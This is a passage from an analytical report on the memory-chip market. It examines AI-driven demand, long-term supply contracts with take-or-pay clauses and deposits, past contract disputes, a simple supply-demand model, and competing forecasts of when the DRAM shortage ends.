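IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) takes the opposite view to Shih's, stating that memory is "no longer a cyclical commodity". It argues that AI demand compounds because each new application adds to a base that the next one builds on, whereas demand for phones and PCs rises and falls with the seasons and upgrades.

A glut can occur even if demand lasts. PC sales were still growing when the 1996 crash began. If makers build for 60% growth and demand grows by only 20%, they will have too much capacity.

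IDC also writes that supply is "being managed", which is easier with three large makers than with twenty. But the same three companies had gluts in 2019 and 2023. Micron's new spending plans suggest it is becoming less cautious, or at least believes its customers' forecasts.

Slower technical progress is a better reason to expect a different ending. In the 1990s, makers could double or triple a line's output by converting it, which they can no longer do. SK Hynix's managers told investors that more fabs do not mean more supply, since advanced products need more production resources (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

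Slow progress makes a crash as sudden as the one in 1996 less likely, but it does not rule out a glut. Progress was already slow before the gluts of 2019 and 2023, and customers' inventories and a drop in orders were enough to cause them.

Another argument is that makers now produce much of their output to order. A supplier has to qualify its HBM for a particular processor, and SK Hynix has already agreed volumes and prices for 2027 with its main HBM customers. Hutcheson thinks the memory market is still fundamentally cyclical but less so than before, because most HBM is not a commodity.

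HBM probably accounts for less than a tenth of all DRAM bits, though, and the market has affected its price too. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that HBM was selling for nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM, despite costing about three times as much to make. HBM prices for 2027 are higher, but they reflect the present shortage.

HBM could make a glut in ordinary DRAM worse. If HBM orders fell by half, a maker that used 20 of every 100 wafers for HBM could move ten of them to ordinary DRAM, raising its ordinary DRAM output by 12.5% without a new factory. A fall in AI spending would probably reduce server makers' demand for ordinary DRAM at the same time.

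Flash memory may already be following the old cycle of shortage and glut. TrendForce expects supply to loosen in the second half of 2027 despite demand from AI, as new fabs open while phone and PC sales remain weak. A sudden increase in AI agents' use of fast storage could absorb some of the extra output.

### How long-term agreements work

The makers' main protection is a new kind of contract. Memory contracts used to fix a price for a month or a quarter, and sometimes volumes for a year. The new ones typically last about five years and contain some combination of volume commitments, price limits and advance payments.

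A volume commitment requires the customer to buy a set amount. Under a "take-or-pay" clause, the customer must pay for the chips even if it doesn't want them. A minimum price protects the maker when the market falls, and a maximum price protects the customer when it rises. A prepayment or deposit is money the maker can keep if the customer breaks its promise.

In an example with invented figures, a cloud company agrees to buy 100 million gigabytes of memory a year for five years. It pays the market price, but never less than $6 or more than $14 a gigabyte. It also pays a deposit of $600 million, a fifth of the contract's value at the minimum price.

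| Market price per gigabyte | Contract price | Annual bill under the contract | Annual cost at the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $14 | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $10 | $10 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $4 | $6 | $600 million | $400 million |

At $4, the contract costs the company $200 million a year more than buying on the open market. With four years left, the company would save $800 million by leaving but lose its $600 million deposit. The deposit alone would not keep the company in the contract, so the maker would have to rely on the take-or-pay clause.

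The three big makers have signed many such agreements or are negotiating them:

| | Micron | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 26 | With 14 customers | Multi-year agreements with top customers |
| Length | Some run to 2031 | Usually five years | Several years |
| Price | – | Follows the market within an agreed range | – |
| Customers' guarantees | Take-or-pay clauses and $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits | Deposits and other guarantees | Binding commitments |
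| Share covered | At least 35% of revenue through 2030 | More than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Moving towards 60–70% of capacity |

The Samsung figures come from *Samsung* (Chen, 2026), a report on the company's July call with investors. Micron also says that customers have committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output and that most of its negotiations are now about 2028.

Micron estimates that its agreements will bring in about $150 billion more in revenue. That is less than two and a half quarters of revenue at the rate the company expected at the end of 2026, which was $61.5 billion a quarter. If $150 billion were 35% of its revenue through 2030, its total revenue would average about $100 billion a year, well under half that rate.

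The most plausible explanation is that the $150 billion counts only what customers have guaranteed, probably at minimum prices far below 2026 prices. The two figures may also cover different periods. Either way, the agreements seem to protect Micron much better from a collapse in prices than from a return to normal prices.

TechInsights suggests that long-term agreements could reduce price swings, since large buyers will depend less on the spot market. The agreements could also concentrate those swings on buyers without contracts. If contracts cover 60% of output and demand falls 10% short of supply, the whole surplus ends up in the uncontracted 40% of the market and makes up a quarter of the supply there. Customers with more memory than they need may also resell it in that market. A phone maker without a contract could then get the cheapest memory, after paying the most during the shortage.

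The makers' eagerness to sign suggests that they are not sure prices will rise until 2030, because a company that was sure would have little reason to accept a maximum price. 杨 writes in *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺* that SK Hynix signed more long-term contracts partly to protect itself against possible oversupply, even as its chief executive was predicting the worst shortage in the industry's history.

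### If a buyer cannot pay

Companies have sometimes renegotiated take-or-pay contracts. In 2012 the processor company AMD was committed to buying wafers from GlobalFoundries, its former manufacturing arm. PC sales weakened, and that December the two companies renegotiated. AMD paid $320 million to get out of part of its commitment for the year, so it did not have to take chips it could not sell.

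The market for polysilicon, the raw material for both solar cells and chip wafers, is a harsher precedent. A subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld signed take-or-pay contracts with an American supplier, Hemlock, then stopped buying after the price collapsed. In 2016 an American court enforced the contracts and ordered the subsidiary to pay Hemlock about $793 million, which it did not have. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

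Amazon or Microsoft could afford to honour a bad memory contract, but a newer AI company that depends on investors might not be able to. An AI slump would lower memory prices and make it harder for such a company to raise money, so the risk of default is greatest when the memory maker most needs the contract. Micron's deposits equal about a fifth of its $150 billion in future contract revenue, so they would cover only part of the loss if several large customers failed.

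The biggest buyers seem more likely to renegotiate than to default. A memory maker that sues one of its few large customers risks losing that customer's next order to a competitor. It might instead accept a lower price in return for a longer contract, or let the customer delay deliveries. That would spread the maker's losses over more years and weaken the link between its contracts and its forecasts of demand.

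Sellers don't always deliver what buyers expect either. Gerry Chen, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, says his company cannot get enough memory under its contracts. It has to buy the rest on the spot market for 30–50% more, according to Herbst. Memory makers also cut customers' orders in 1988, when contracts were often informal. The new agreements are stricter, but they have only operated in a rising market.

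### How quickly supply could overtake demand

A simple example shows why the date depends so much on AI. Assume that in 2026 the industry supplies 100 units of memory and buyers want 102 at current prices, close to TrendForce's estimate that DRAM supply was 1–2% short. AI accounts for 40 of those 102 units and other uses for 62. Supply grows by 25% a year, and non-AI demand stays the same.

If growth in AI demand slows gradually, from 60% in 2027 to 50%, 40%, 30% and then 20%, supply overtakes demand in 2030:

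| Year | Growth in AI demand | AI demand | Total demand | Supply | Supply compared with demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 40 | 102 | 100 | −2% |
| 2027 | 60% | 64 | 126 | 125 | −1% |
| 2028 | 50% | 96 | 158 | 156 | −1% |
| 2029 | 40% | 134 | 196 | 195 | −1% |
| 2030 | 30% | 175 | 237 | 244 | +3% |
| 2031 | 20% | 210 | 272 | 305 | +12% |

If growth instead slows from 60% to 40% in 2028 and 20% in 2029, supply would be 3% above demand in 2028 and 15% above it in 2029. With the elasticities used earlier, a 15% surplus would lower the price by almost 40%, even though AI companies would still be using 20% more memory than the year before.

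Total demand in the example grows by 24% in 2027, close to SK Hynix's forecast of around 25% for DRAM. SK Hynix also expects cloud companies to increase their investment by more than 60% that year. The later years are much less certain. SK Hynix expects spending on AI data centres to grow by 40% a year until 2030, but spending also rises when prices do, so the amount of memory these data centres buy could grow more slowly.

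The timing of a surplus also depends on AI's starting share of demand and, even more, on how fast supply grows. If AI began with half of demand, the gradual slowdown would not produce a surplus until 2032. If supply grew 20% a year instead of 25%, it would not catch up with demand until 2034. The makers' argument about slow technical progress therefore matters, unless their new fabs make up the difference.

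Real markets would not follow any of these paths for long. Makers would delay equipment when they saw demand weakening, and cheaper memory would revive sales of phones and PCs. Customers would also use up their stocks, as they did in 2019, so the surplus would arrive sooner.

Funding for AI data centres could run short before demand for AI does. TrendForce notes that some cloud companies already had negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning they spent more than their operations brought in. If memory stays expensive, it will take a larger share of their budgets. Ganglani reports that the Bank of Korea estimates spending cuts by big American technology companies could leave South Korean exports as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts.

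### Forecasts for the end of the shortage

Published forecasts range from 2027 to well after 2030, partly because they predict different events. Prices can stop rising, or begin to fall, while some buyers still can't get enough memory.

The table below lists the main forecasts and each forecaster's stake in the outcome. Besides the reports already mentioned, it draws on Morales (2026), *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*; Chiang (2026), *Sigmaintell*; Hwang (2026), *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*; and Udinmwen (2026), *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*.

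| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | November 2026 | Prices stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 | Sells research to makers and buyers |
| Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy | September 2026 | Gap narrows significantly in 2027, with a possible market downturn in 2029 | Sells research |
| Counterpoint | March 2026 | Turning point in 2028 | Sells research |
| Team Group | November 2026 | No balance before the second half of 2028 | Sells modules and profits from rising prices |
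| Samsung | July 2026 | Worse in 2027, lasting through 2028 | Sells memory and is signing long contracts |
| Micron | September 2026 | Tighter in 2027 and 2028, with no end in sight | Sells memory and is signing long contracts |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | Demand exceeds supply through 2030 | Sells memory and is signing long contracts |
| Adata, a Taiwanese module maker | July 2026 | Could last another decade | Sells modules |

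Memory makers mostly expect a longer shortage than research firms do. The makers may be biased, since customers who expect scarcity will sign longer contracts at higher prices. They also know more than outsiders about what their customers plan to buy, but those plans may include orders that customers would cancel if memory became plentiful.

SK Hynix has predicted a longer shortage as prices have risen. In October 2025 it expected HBM to remain scarce through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). The following July its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said demand would exceed the company's capacity beyond 2030. He spoke just after the company raised $26.5 billion by selling shares in the United States, so it had another reason to sound confident.

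TrendForce has less to gain from predicting a particular date, but it has also changed its emphasis. In July it expected the gap between DRAM supply and demand to widen in 2027 and prices to keep rising. By November it expected prices to stabilise that year. Both forecasts could be right if prices rise early in 2027 and then level off. TrendForce's independence does not guarantee accurate forecasts, since it badly underestimated the price rises of late 2025.

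Past forecasts are a reason to distrust confident dates from either group. In late 1988, a Toshiba executive predicted three more years of shortage, a few months before supply began to recover. Dataquest, which sold research rather than memory, foresaw no DRAM downturn in the second half of the 1990s. But in 2017, Gartner correctly predicted a fall in 2019 because new capacity was on its way.
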